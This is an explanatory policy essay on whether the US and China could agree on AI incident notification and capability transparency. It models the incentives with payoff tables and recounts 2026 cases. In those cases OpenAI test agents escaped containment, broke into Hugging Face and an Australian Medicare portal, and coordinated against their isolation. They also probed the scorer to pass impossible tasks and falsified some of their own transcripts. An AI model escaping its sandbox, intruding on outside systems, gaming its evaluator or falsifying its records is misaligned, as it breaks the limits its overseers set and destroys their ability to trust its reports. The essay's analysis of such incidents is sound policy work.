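# AI Risks and a Basic Code of Conduct Between Rival States: Capability Transparency and Incident Management

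## Rivalry, shared risk and what a code of conduct would be

A code of conduct between states is a set of stated rules, usually political rather than legally binding, that limits how the states act but not what they own. The United States and China compete for the lead in artificial intelligence (AI), yet either could be harmed by an AI system that escapes its developer's control, upsets financial markets or helps criminals commit large-scale fraud. The question is whether this shared risk can support such a code. This became a practical question in 2026, after AI agents (programs that carry out computer tasks by themselves) belonging to the American company OpenAI broke into outside systems and the two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents.

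### The commitments and their limits

The narrowest commitment is a promise to give warning. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or contributes to, serious harm or unauthorised action; a near miss is an incident that stopped short of harm. An incident channel is an agreed line between named offices for warning of such events and asking about them, and a hotline is one built for urgent use. The states also need a notification threshold, meaning the severity or type of event at which one must tell the other. These definitions matter a good deal. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether "incident" would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line.

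Capability transparency requires more, because it means telling another state, in whole or in part, what dangerous capabilities a model has and how its developer tested for them. A dangerous capability is one that could cause large-scale harm, such as the ability to carry out advanced cyberattacks or help make biological weapons. New dangerous capabilities tend to appear in frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. They spread further when a developer publishes an open-weight model, because anyone with the hardware can download its trained parameters and run or change the model.

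Diplomats would class most of the code of conduct as confidence-building measures, which are steps such as notices, visits or contact lines that lower the chance of one state misreading another. These measures are meant to guard against escalation, in which a dispute becomes more severe whether or not either side intends it.

An arms-control treaty differs from a code of conduct because it limits what states may own or build. It therefore depends heavily on verification, meaning any method by which one party checks that another is keeping a commitment. A Financial Times column, reprinted in The Irish Times as *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, calls for an AI disarmament treaty between the United States and China but predicts that attempts at regulation will fail. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) explains why a treaty on AI in general would struggle. Inspectors can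 hardly tell military AI from civilian AI, and both are spread through the economy, so any inspection thorough enough to be useful would also expose much else. Katzke and Futerman make an exception for a ban on superintelligence projects, which they expect to need very large and visible data centres. A code of conduct avoids much of this difficulty because it does not limit which models states may own or build.

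A code of conduct also differs from a technical standard, which tells engineers how to build, test or label something and contains no promise from one government to another. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a common definition of an AI incident could let separate national monitoring systems work together. A code that required states to notify each other of incidents would need the same definition.

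The same paper uses "collaboration" for parties who pursue a goal jointly, as the partners in the International Space Station do, and "coordination" for parties who agree on a goal and then pursue it separately. Unlike joint research, a code of conduct is coordination in this sense, because two states can follow the same rule without sharing a laboratory. This removes some of the risks that Bucknall and colleagues list for joint work, such as a partner hiding a backdoor in shared software.

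### Accidents, crime and deliberate use

AI can harm a state from across a border in three ways: by accident, through criminals and other non-state actors, or through a deliberate act by a rival government.

Accidents include loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its developer's authority and the developer cannot promptly stop or correct it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, gives the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The country with the hospital wants to know what is happening and how to stop it. The country where the AI system came from gains nothing from the shutdown and has a strong reason to avoid being blamed for an act of war. Their interests differ over compensation and publicity, but in the first hours both want the key facts established.

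Crime also gives rival states a common interest. A gang can sit in one country, rent computers in a second and rob people in a third, and no government can deal with all of that alone. Bucknall and colleagues cite US–China agreements against money laundering through cryptocurrency as an example of rivals cooperating for this reason. But both sides have to face real harm, at roughly the same time. A government that loses little to a gang on its territory, or finds the gang useful, has much less reason to act than one whose citizens are losing their savings.

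The rivals' interests do not overlap in this way when one plans to use AI against the other. A state planning an AI-assisted attack wants surprise, and a rule against the attack would require it to give up something it values. Threats of retaliation or a bargain in which both sides give something up may restrain it, but a shared wish to avoid accidents will not.

The victim of an intrusion may not know whether it was an accident or an attack, which complicates this division. Attribution, the work of establishing who or what caused an intrusion and whether anyone intended it, takes time, and an agent that has moved beyond its test environment can leave much the same traces as a hostile operator. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, said that if an agent reached sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other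 that no attack was under way. Deliberate attacks don't themselves give the rivals a common interest, but the risk of mistaking an accident for one is a large part of what makes a warning about an accident valuable. An attacker therefore also has a reason to lie and call its attack an accident.

There is some evidence that both governments see the risk of accidents. A safety framework from TC260, a Chinese standards committee, names models that deceive their evaluators and models that break out of test environments, according to the analyst Poe Zhao in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, though the framework is guidance and not law. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue with Beijing should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay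 clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), argues in its *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that a shared perception of threat may be enough to get rivals to talk. That seems plausible, but whether an official would then call the other side during an incident depends on the consequences of making the call.

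### When a warning pays

Suppose that an agent under test in one country gets loose and disrupts a power company's computers in another. The numbers below are invented, purely to show the reasoning. If the country of origin stays silent, the other country misreads the unexplained incident as an attack with probability *p*. A prompt notice cuts this probability to *q*. A misreading costs the notifier *L*, through retaliation, sanctions or a military alert. Disclosure costs *c*, which covers embarrassment, legal claims and whatever the rival learns about the system that failed. Silence has an expected cost of *pL*, and notice has an expected cost of *qL* + *c*, so notice pays when

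(*p* − *q*)*L* > *c*.

If *p* = 5%, *q* = 1% and *L* = 100, giving notice reduces the expected loss from 5 to 1. If disclosure itself adds a loss of 2, the notifier expects to lose 3 in total and does better to give notice. If disclosure adds a loss of 6, the total rises to 7, so staying silent is better.

Reducing the chance of a misreading tends to require disclosing more. The bare message "this was an accident" reveals little, but an attacker would send it too, so a careful recipient discounts it. If it lowers the chance of a misreading only from 5% to 4%, the saving is 1, and even a disclosure cost of 2 is too high. Server logs or the time at which the developer lost control would be more convincing but would also reveal more. The best evidence to include in a notice is persuasive without revealing much. Technology sharing offers a precedent. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the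 early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without compromising sensitive weapons information.

The formula also shows that a developer is most tempted to stay silent when it believes the other side will never find the intrusion. In that case *p* is close to zero, and a notice may create the suspicion it was meant to calm.

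The sum so far includes only the notifier's losses, but the recipient avoids a crisis too. Suppose the recipient's benefit is also 4 and each state has one incident to report. The table shows each state's gain compared with both staying silent, again using invented numbers.

| What the two states do | Notice costs 2 | Notice costs 2, but works only if both have joined the channel | Notice costs 6 |
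|---|---|---|---|
| Both notify | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Only this state notifies | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Only the rival notifies | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Neither notifies | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A state should give notice whatever its rival does if doing so lowers its payoff by 2 and the notice reaches someone who can act on it. A new channel may not meet the second condition. The message may arrive at an office with nobody on duty, or describe the event in terms that the recipient does not recognise, and the sender then loses 2 for nothing. Joining a new channel is therefore a coordination problem: each state wants to join if the other joins, neither wants to join alone, and once both are in, neither gains by leaving. The channel needs agreed definitions, named offices, rehearsals and some assurance that the other end is staffed. It has little need of inspectors, because states would gain little by cheating.

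When notice costs 6, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, which *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) defines as a game where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Here silence earns a state 4 instead of 2 if its rival notifies, and 0 instead of −2 if its rival stays silent. Both states would still prefer a rule that both obeyed, but good definitions are not enough to secure compliance. The states also need a way to detect silence and a penalty for it.

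### Why disclosing capabilities is harder

Most capability disclosures seem to require a state to give up some advantage over its rival. For example, an American developer might find that its new model can discover unknown flaws in widely used software. If Washington tells Beijing, Chinese agencies can repair their own networks, Chinese developers learn that the ability is within reach, and American intelligence services may lose a tool. Washington also benefits, because criminals will have fewer flaws to exploit and Beijing may be less inclined to imagine something worse, but much of the benefit goes to Beijing.

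In an invented example, a state that discloses loses 6 points and gains 1, while its rival gains 8. If both disclose, each ends up 3 points better off. If only one discloses, it ends up 5 points worse off and its rival 8 points better off. This is a prisoner's dilemma with a large penalty for disclosing first. If only one state has such a model, there is no exchange to propose.

Verifying a disclosure can also put the disclosing state at risk. Katzke and Futerman, drawing on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, describe a trade-off between transparency and security, in which monitoring must reveal enough to show compliance but not so much that it endangers the monitored state. States can sometimes ease this trade-off by agreeing in advance on what inspectors may see. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory,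 allows only certified sensors of a set resolution. AI testing has no settled equivalent. Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals would find it harder to cooperate on joint model evaluations than on research into verification methods or on shared protocols, and they note that tests for chemical, biological or nuclear capabilities can involve national-security information.

Some authors deny that AI rivalry is a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman model a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers mutual restraint even to racing alone and races only because it fears the other will. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for a mutual race, 2 for a state that races alone and 0 for one that holds back alone. (Their printed table, read in the usual order, swaps the last two values, but the definition in their text requires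 the order given here.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival's restraint is above one in nine. If mutual restraint is worth 3 instead of 10, that chance must exceed one in two. Verification can therefore be far from perfect if both sides think a race is terrible, but it has to be much better if they think a race is only wasteful.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches the same ranking of outcomes. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models built on classic games, instead treats capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. The disagreement is about what a government expects to gain by winning. Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would bring overwhelming military power, and argue that anything so powerful is too dangerous to race for. A government that expects only ordinary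 military and commercial advantages from a better model has no such reason to hold back. The prisoner's dilemma is probably the safer assumption for the disclosure of a current model's test results.

### The relative-gains objection

Everything above assumes that a state cares only whether a deal leaves it better off. Realists in international relations theory doubt this. They argue that because no authority stands above states to protect them, a state must consider how a rival might later use its gains, and may refuse a deal that benefits both if the rival gains more.

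Concern about a rival's relative gains can change whether a state should notify. Suppose a state values an outcome at its own gain minus *k* times the amount by which the rival's gain exceeds its own. In the earlier example, the notice lowers the sender's payoff by 2 and always reaches a working office. Notifying alone gives this state 2 and the rival 4, which the state now values at 2 − 2*k*. If the rival notifies, staying silent is worth 4 + 2*k* and notifying in return is worth 6. Once *k* is greater than 1, silence is better whether or not the rival notifies, and even this notice becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

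US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" for America on AI, as Seth reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). In Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said of any Chinese commitment on AI that "we don't have trust and we can't verify". He was objecting to the idea that China would slow its development of advanced AI. The objection is strong in that case, because a hidden breach could change which country leads. A false or missing incident notice also does damage, but it seldom gives either country the lead.

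Institutionalists such as the political scientist Robert Keohane accept that states are self-interested and that nobody enforces their promises. They reply that states deal with each other repeatedly, and that institutions make it easier to learn who kept a promise and to answer a breach in kind. In the game where giving notice lowers a state's payoff by 6, a state that breaks the rule once gains 2. If the rival then stops giving notice permanently, the state that broke the rule loses 2 in every later round. Keeping the rule is therefore worthwhile if each round counts for at least half as much as the one before it and the rival finds out about the breach.

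The reply is weakest on that proviso. *The Tragedy of Productivity* argues that in AI development the conditions for cooperation fail even when the game repeats. A government that expects one decisive breakthrough will not care much about later rounds. Incident notices are a better case for the institutionalists, since incidents recur and both states benefit, though perhaps not equally. A state whose companies operate more frontier agents would probably send more warnings than it receives, and a government worried about relative gains would notice the imbalance.

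### Four questions for every case

Rivals have already made similar promises about naval encounters, nuclear accidents, epidemics and commercial hacking. The same four questions apply to those promises and to the new proposals for AI.

- Whose interest did the commitment serve? A general interest in safety is not enough here: each side needs its own reason to comply, including the side that has the accident.
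- What did the states promise? "Notify without delay if an agent enters a foreign network" leaves less room for evasion than "strengthen communication".
- Did they keep the promise under strain? Routine messages prove little. The telling cases are those in which disclosure was embarrassing or relations were already bad.
- What carries over to AI? A ship at sea has a flag and a captain, and radiation sets off detectors in neighbouring countries. An AI agent may have neither flag nor captain, and the first people to know that it has escaped may be employees of a private company.

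## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

AI agents belonging to OpenAI entered computer systems without permission, first in Australia in June 2026 and then at an American company in July. Nobody at OpenAI had ordered either intrusion. Both cases left a fairly full record of who knew what and when, so they allow a first check of whether the owner of a runaway agent and the agent's victim both want the facts established quickly.

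### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. OpenAI says in its August technical report that it had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. Agents got past the environment's controls on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They ran their own commands on 41 of the processes that serve its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

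OpenAI let three outside researchers study what the agents had done. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that had found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI meant to keep each one isolated. These agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that a mistake in the test had made impossible, and were looking for another way to pass. The researchers judged that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

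That judgement rests on the messages and on about 1,300 transcripts that include the models' reasoning as they worked. It calls for some caution because OpenAI supplied the data and could redact non-public information, and because the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. Still, this is far better evidence of motive than the victim of an intrusion usually gets. A month earlier, Fortune (2026) had reported that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, a natural guess from the outside.

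OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice the problem. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. Staff repaired the system and resumed the tests on 7 July, a day before the agents got out again.

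Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data was affected, not yet knowing that its own agents were involved. After a new alert on 19 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI system during its own investigation. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

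The victim heard from the responsible company nine days after the break-in began and four days after it had announced the incident. The two companies established who was responsible by comparing evidence. They could do this within a day because they were business partners under the same legal system and had no reason to suspect each other of espionage.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case is the clearest example so far of a company's AI system entering another state's government system. An internal OpenAI agent assigned to research public spending on medicines failed to get the data elsewhere, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, did not know about the break-in.

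The dates below come mainly from government emails and text messages released in November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order. The account of the October hearing comes from The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data. |
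| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the intrusion, which it found while reviewing old training and test runs. |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tip-offs from the public. |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia staff find the email during a daily check. |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the security flaw is real. |
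| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security offices have now heard about the incident. |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it publicly. |
| 6 October | Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologises to a parliamentary committee and says the company's response "was not good enough". |

OpenAI emailed the Australian government 83 days after the intrusion, or 84 counting from the American date of the intrusion to the Australian date of the email. For roughly the first 54 days, neither OpenAI nor the Australian government seems to have noticed the intrusion. OpenAI then knew about it for about 29 days before telling Australia. The email went to a public inbox, and the news took another nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office, 92 days after the intrusion.

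The 29-day delay was OpenAI's choice. Kwon told the committee that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also said that staff had seen the matter as technical and so had written to their technical counterparts, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports. These explanations suggest that OpenAI had no settled idea of whom to tell, or how sure it had to be before telling them, rather than that it was covering anything up.

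Waiting for the facts did not make the notice reliable either. The September email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but a news agency report from the day of the hearing, Infobae's *OpenAI dice que su respuesta ante la infiltración en la sanidad australiana* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model viewed.

### Other developers

Models from companies other than OpenAI also broke into outside systems. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May, according to bzh.life's Ukrainian news report *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*.

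These numbers are probably a poor guide to how common such intrusions are, because they depend on how thoroughly each company has searched. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025, and by the October hearing it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no case involving an Australian government website.

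All the developers in these cases are American, but similar incidents involving Chinese agents may have gone unreported. The public learned of the Medicare intrusion only because OpenAI searched its own records and then wrote to the victim. If a developer did neither, the public record would show no intrusion. The Chinese safety framework mentioned earlier lists escape from test environments as a risk, but this is not evidence that it has happened.

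### What the victim could know

Kwon agreed at the hearing that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email. Going by OpenAI's later description, someone at Services Australia who looked at the server on the morning of 19 June could have found that an outsider had made it carry out instructions, read some internal files and created a small test file. These traces might have been left by an AI agent looking for figures on medical spending or by a person checking whether the server was worth coming back to.

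Hugging Face investigated the intrusion into its own systems in much more detail but faced a similar ambiguity. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was working out, with some caution, what it could do. That was reassuring once everybody knew whose agent it was, but an intelligence officer entering a foreign network for the first time would also explore cautiously and try not to break anything.

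The victim's evidence can therefore show what an intruder did, and sometimes which machines it came through, but it is much less useful for establishing who started the operation or why. OpenAI held the best evidence on those two questions, which was the task it had set and the reasoning the models had written down.

Even after the email, the Australian government lacked important facts. Albanese mentioned three more websites when he announced the incident, but investigators were still trying to find out which other government systems the agents had reached, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By 6 October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state sites. METR expects a full investigation of such an incident to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder, although a narrower one could supply the basic facts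 sooner. A government deciding how to respond in the first few days will lack most of this information.

### A hypothetical case between the United States and China

No such case has been reported, but suppose that an unreleased American model with a similar research task breaks into a Chinese provincial health insurance system, and that Chinese security staff notice within a week. They see an intruder using commercial cloud servers and login details that anyone could have found online. If the incident resembles the one at Hugging Face, they also see hundreds of sessions that share tools and divide up the work. The staff have often dealt with foreign intelligence services but perhaps never with a runaway agent, so they first assume that a foreign service is responsible.

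Chinese officials ask the US government about the intrusion. American officials check with their own agencies, find no such operation, and truthfully say so. The developer can't correct them because it doesn't know either, and if it is as slow as OpenAI was in June, it won't find out for another seven weeks. The US government then has to tell China that the intruder was American after all. To Chinese officials, this could easily look as if the US government lied and changed its story after being caught.

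The reverse case would be at least as difficult. If a Chinese company's agent were found in an American hospital network, US officials would have to decide whether the company had been working for its government, and they would probably give little weight to the company's account.

Such a misunderstanding would probably not start a war. The two countries have long accused each other of spying and have so far not gone to war over it. An intrusion into a statistics portal would probably lead to an angry statement and perhaps some sanctions. The danger is greater if the agent enters a power grid or a military supply network, because an attacker would need access to those systems before a conflict, so access alone could look like preparation for one. The danger is greater still if the intrusion happens during a crisis over something else.

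### Does this amount to a shared interest?

These incidents support only limited conclusions, partly because the victims were friendly. Australia is an American ally that wants investment from American AI companies. When its parliament asked OpenAI to explain itself, a senior executive flew to Sydney and apologised. The incidents show that disclosure was slow even when honesty carried fairly little risk, but they can't show that anyone would be as open with a rival. In the previous section's inequality, dealing with a rival raises both the cost of disclosure *c* and the loss from a misreading *L*, and these cases don't show which would rise more.

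The harm was also limited. The Medicare portal held aggregate statistics, OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". A sceptic could fairly say that the supposed shared interest is in avoiding disasters that have not happened. But Maurice Chiodo of the University of Cambridge, quoted by bzh.life, thought the Australian case might be a serious step up from earlier incidents. He has a point, since the damage was small mainly because of what the portal contained. The agent could run commands and write files there, and at Hugging Face the agents obtained administrator-level access to part of the company's infrastructure. The same access to a hospital's live systems would be more dangerous.

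A more damaging objection is that diplomacy addresses the wrong part of the problem. OpenAI could have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion by stopping the tests in May, June or early July, and no agreement with a foreign government would have made its on-call staff more suspicious. Better monitoring also speeds up disclosure. OpenAI now watches models in real time during tests, and Kwon said this had allowed it to warn the state government of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. In the Medicare case, even a perfect communication line between governments could have cut at most 38 of the 92 days, because nobody could have used it during the other 54.

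This objection seems right about priorities. A government that promises prompt warning can keep that promise only if its companies notice and report their own incidents. Australia now plans to make such reports compulsory, according to Jose, in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. But better containment doesn't remove the need for a warning when containment fails. It also does little to reassure a rival, which can't see into the laboratory and so can't tell whether an intrusion came from a containment failure or an order.

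### The false-accident excuse

Each genuine accident makes it a little easier for an attacker to pass off a real attack as one.

How far a victim should believe a claim that an intrusion was an accident depends a good deal on when the claim arrives. In an example with invented numbers, 20 of 100 intrusions are accidents and 80 are deliberate. The victim has already discovered each intrusion and traced it to the other country before any claim is made. Owners of runaway agents admit to 18 of the 20 accidents. Attackers who have been caught have little to lose by claiming an accident, and do so in 24 of the 80 deliberate cases. Only 18 of the 42 claims, or 43%, are true.

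Now suppose the claim arrives before the victim has noticed anything. Owners are more tempted to keep quiet, so they report only 10 of the 20 accidents. But an attacker who announces an undiscovered intrusion loses the access the attack was meant to gain, so perhaps one in a hundred would do it. That gives 0.8 false claims on average, so about 93% of claims are true.

A notice sent before the victim has found the intrusion is therefore harder to fake than one sent afterward. OpenAI's email to Services Australia was slow, but it revealed an intrusion that Australia had not found. Its message to Hugging Face took only nine days, but it came after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion. Between rivals, a notice like the one to Australia would be more convincing, but it is also the kind that a developer is most tempted not to send.

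An attacker could get around this test. It gives up little by confessing if it has already copied what it wanted or expects the victim to discover the intrusion soon. It could also confess to one intrusion to distract from another. In such cases the recipient would still need the developer's records.

Those records can themselves be falsified. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts because they believed the scorer would read them. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale. So an honest developer could hand over a record that is wrong in places. A dishonest one could falsify much more, and a rival government would find it hard to tell the two apart. The outside researchers at OpenAI had six days on the premises and access to over a thousand unredacted transcripts. It is hard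 to imagine an American laboratory offering that to Chinese investigators, or a Chinese laboratory offering it to Americans.

Another approach is to make the excuse of an accident less useful. Discussing changes to Australian criminal law, Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded", according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If states applied the same idea to each other, the country an agent came from would have to answer for the damage even if nobody had intended it, so an attacker would gain less by falsely claiming an accident. However, a country would also have more to lose by admitting a real accident. Australia expects to address the same problem at home by giving companies some protection from penalties if they report in time. Two rival governments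 could similarly agree that the country of origin always pays for the damage but faces no further retaliation if it reports the incident before the victim discovers it.

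## AI and the stability of financial markets

The intrusions of 2026 did little damage beyond the organisations the agents entered. Trouble in the financial system spreads much further, because banks and investors in different countries own the same assets and rely on the same software and payment networks. AI could start such trouble if trading systems reacted to bad news in the same way and turned a modest fall in prices into a crash, or if attackers used AI to break into banks and payment systems. Regulators have better evidence for the cyber risk. Treasury Secretary Bessent raised it with American banks in spring 2026 and then linked it to talks with China.

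### How trading systems amplify a fall

A fall in prices can cause further falls if it makes other investors sell. Suppose that bad news lowers prices by 1%, and that each fall makes automated systems sell enough to cause another fall *r* times as large. The total fall is then 1/(1 − *r*)%, which is about 1.4% when *r* = 0.3 and 5% when *r* = 0.8. If *r* reaches 1, prices keep falling until outside buyers step in or someone halts trading. Systems with different strategies keep *r* low, because some buy what others sell. Many firms may come to rely on similar AI models, which would raise *r* without any one firm noticing.

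Something close to this happened in the flash crash of 6 May 2010, although the programs were far simpler than today's AI. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate American futures and share markets, reconstructed the day in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Worries about European debt had already pushed the main share indices down by more than 4%. At 2.32 pm a fund manager's program began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index. CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton valued them at over $4 billion in *Crash Cart* (2010).

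The fund manager had set the program to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time", as the regulators put it (quoted in Mother Jones, 2010). High-frequency traders, whose computers hold positions only briefly, bought many of the contracts and resold them, often to one another. They traded nearly 140,000 contracts but seldom held more than a few thousand, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster, even though few buyers were keeping the contracts. The indices fell another 5–6% within minutes. The Dow Jones Industrial Average lost nearly 1,000 points before recovering to close 348 down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

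At 2.45 pm an automatic safeguard at CME, the exchange where the E-Mini trades, paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. The disruption had already spread to individual shares, but most of them were back near their earlier prices by about 3 pm.

The regulators took almost five months to publish their findings on the crash, and Chilton stressed that there was "no one culprit". CME Group (2010) described the large sale as genuine hedging and said that its own markets had functioned properly. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake orders that they said had contributed to the crash. No one could have got a reliable answer on the afternoon of 6 May about whether the crash was an accident.

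Circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading after a large price move, already covered the whole share market in 2010, but the market's fall was not quite large enough to trigger them. In June the SEC approved new ones that paused trading in an individual share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Regulators later replaced these with price bands. Such rules should work on AI trading too, since they respond to prices regardless of why a program is selling. They give people time to investigate, though they can't supply buyers if the bad news is real.

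### What officials have observed

Officials still treat a market crash caused by AI trading as mostly hypothetical. In April 2025 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* described how more advanced AI trading might lead firms to hold similar positions and act alike under stress. A year later the Bank was planning tests of this "herding", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The plan suggests that the Bank had no real case to study. *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, by Tobias Adrian (2026) for the International Monetary Fund, says that some AI-based funds already adjust their holdings much faster than traditional ones, but only that future flash crashes "may" come from many AI systems reacting in parallel.

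Evidence is lacking partly because there is too little data. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions, said in October 2025 that authorities were at an "early stage" in tracking AI risks. It listed correlations between markets among the hardest things to monitor (Insurance Journal, *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up*, 2025). In November, Sibel Oezcan (2025) of the FSB's staff told a seminar that AI adoption had increased but was "not yet transformational". So AI trading has probably not changed markets much so far, but regulators might not see such a change coming.

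There are at least some measurements for cyberattacks. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026) cites two figures from the security company CrowdStrike, neither specific to banks. Activity by attackers using AI rose 89% between 2024 and 2025, and the average time an intruder needed to move from the first compromised machine to others fell to 29 minutes. The 89% deserves some caution because CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks and can count only what it detects.

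Two payment outages, at the Bank of England in 2023 and in the euro area's TARGET services in February 2025, have been cited as proof that operational trouble can spill into core markets. Both were technical failures, not attacks. The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) describes an AI-assisted attack that shuts several banks at once and starts a run on others, but only as a hypothetical scenario.

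Officials became more worried during 2026. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, stated that advances in frontier AI had already increased cyber and operational risks to financial stability, which is an assessment of risk rather than a count of losses. In August, Financial Stability Board chair Andrew Bailey told the finance ministers of the G20 group of large economies that cyber risk from frontier AI was the "most immediate concern". He asked firms to prepare for simultaneous disruption at several institutions, according to The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*.

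Bailey also warned that high share prices, borrowing and optimism about AI could make a market correction worse, according to the FSB's (2026) summary of the letter. A fall in overpriced AI shares could do great damage, but it would be an ordinary investment loss, so neither government would have an incident to report.

### Mythos and the American banks

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. According to Adrian and colleagues, the model found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in the company's tests, across every major operating system and web browser. One of the flaws was 27 years old. The UK's AI Security Institute confirmed that Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network without human help. Banks run much of the same software as everyone else, so one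 flaw can expose many of them at once.

On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large American banks to the Treasury at short notice. The banks included Citigroup, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, and regulators consider all of them important to the stability of the financial system, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). White House adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting in a television interview, Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported. The Bank of Canada met Canada's major banks about Mythos three days later.

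David Lawder of Reuters reported that by mid-May the Treasury was working with the 11 largest banks to repair flaws in their software and planned to do the same with smaller ones. The FSB (2026) warned in June that rushed or badly executed repairs could add to the problem. The IMF thought banks had some protection because access to such models was limited and outsiders could not easily study the specialised software that banks use. It expected both protections to weaken quickly.

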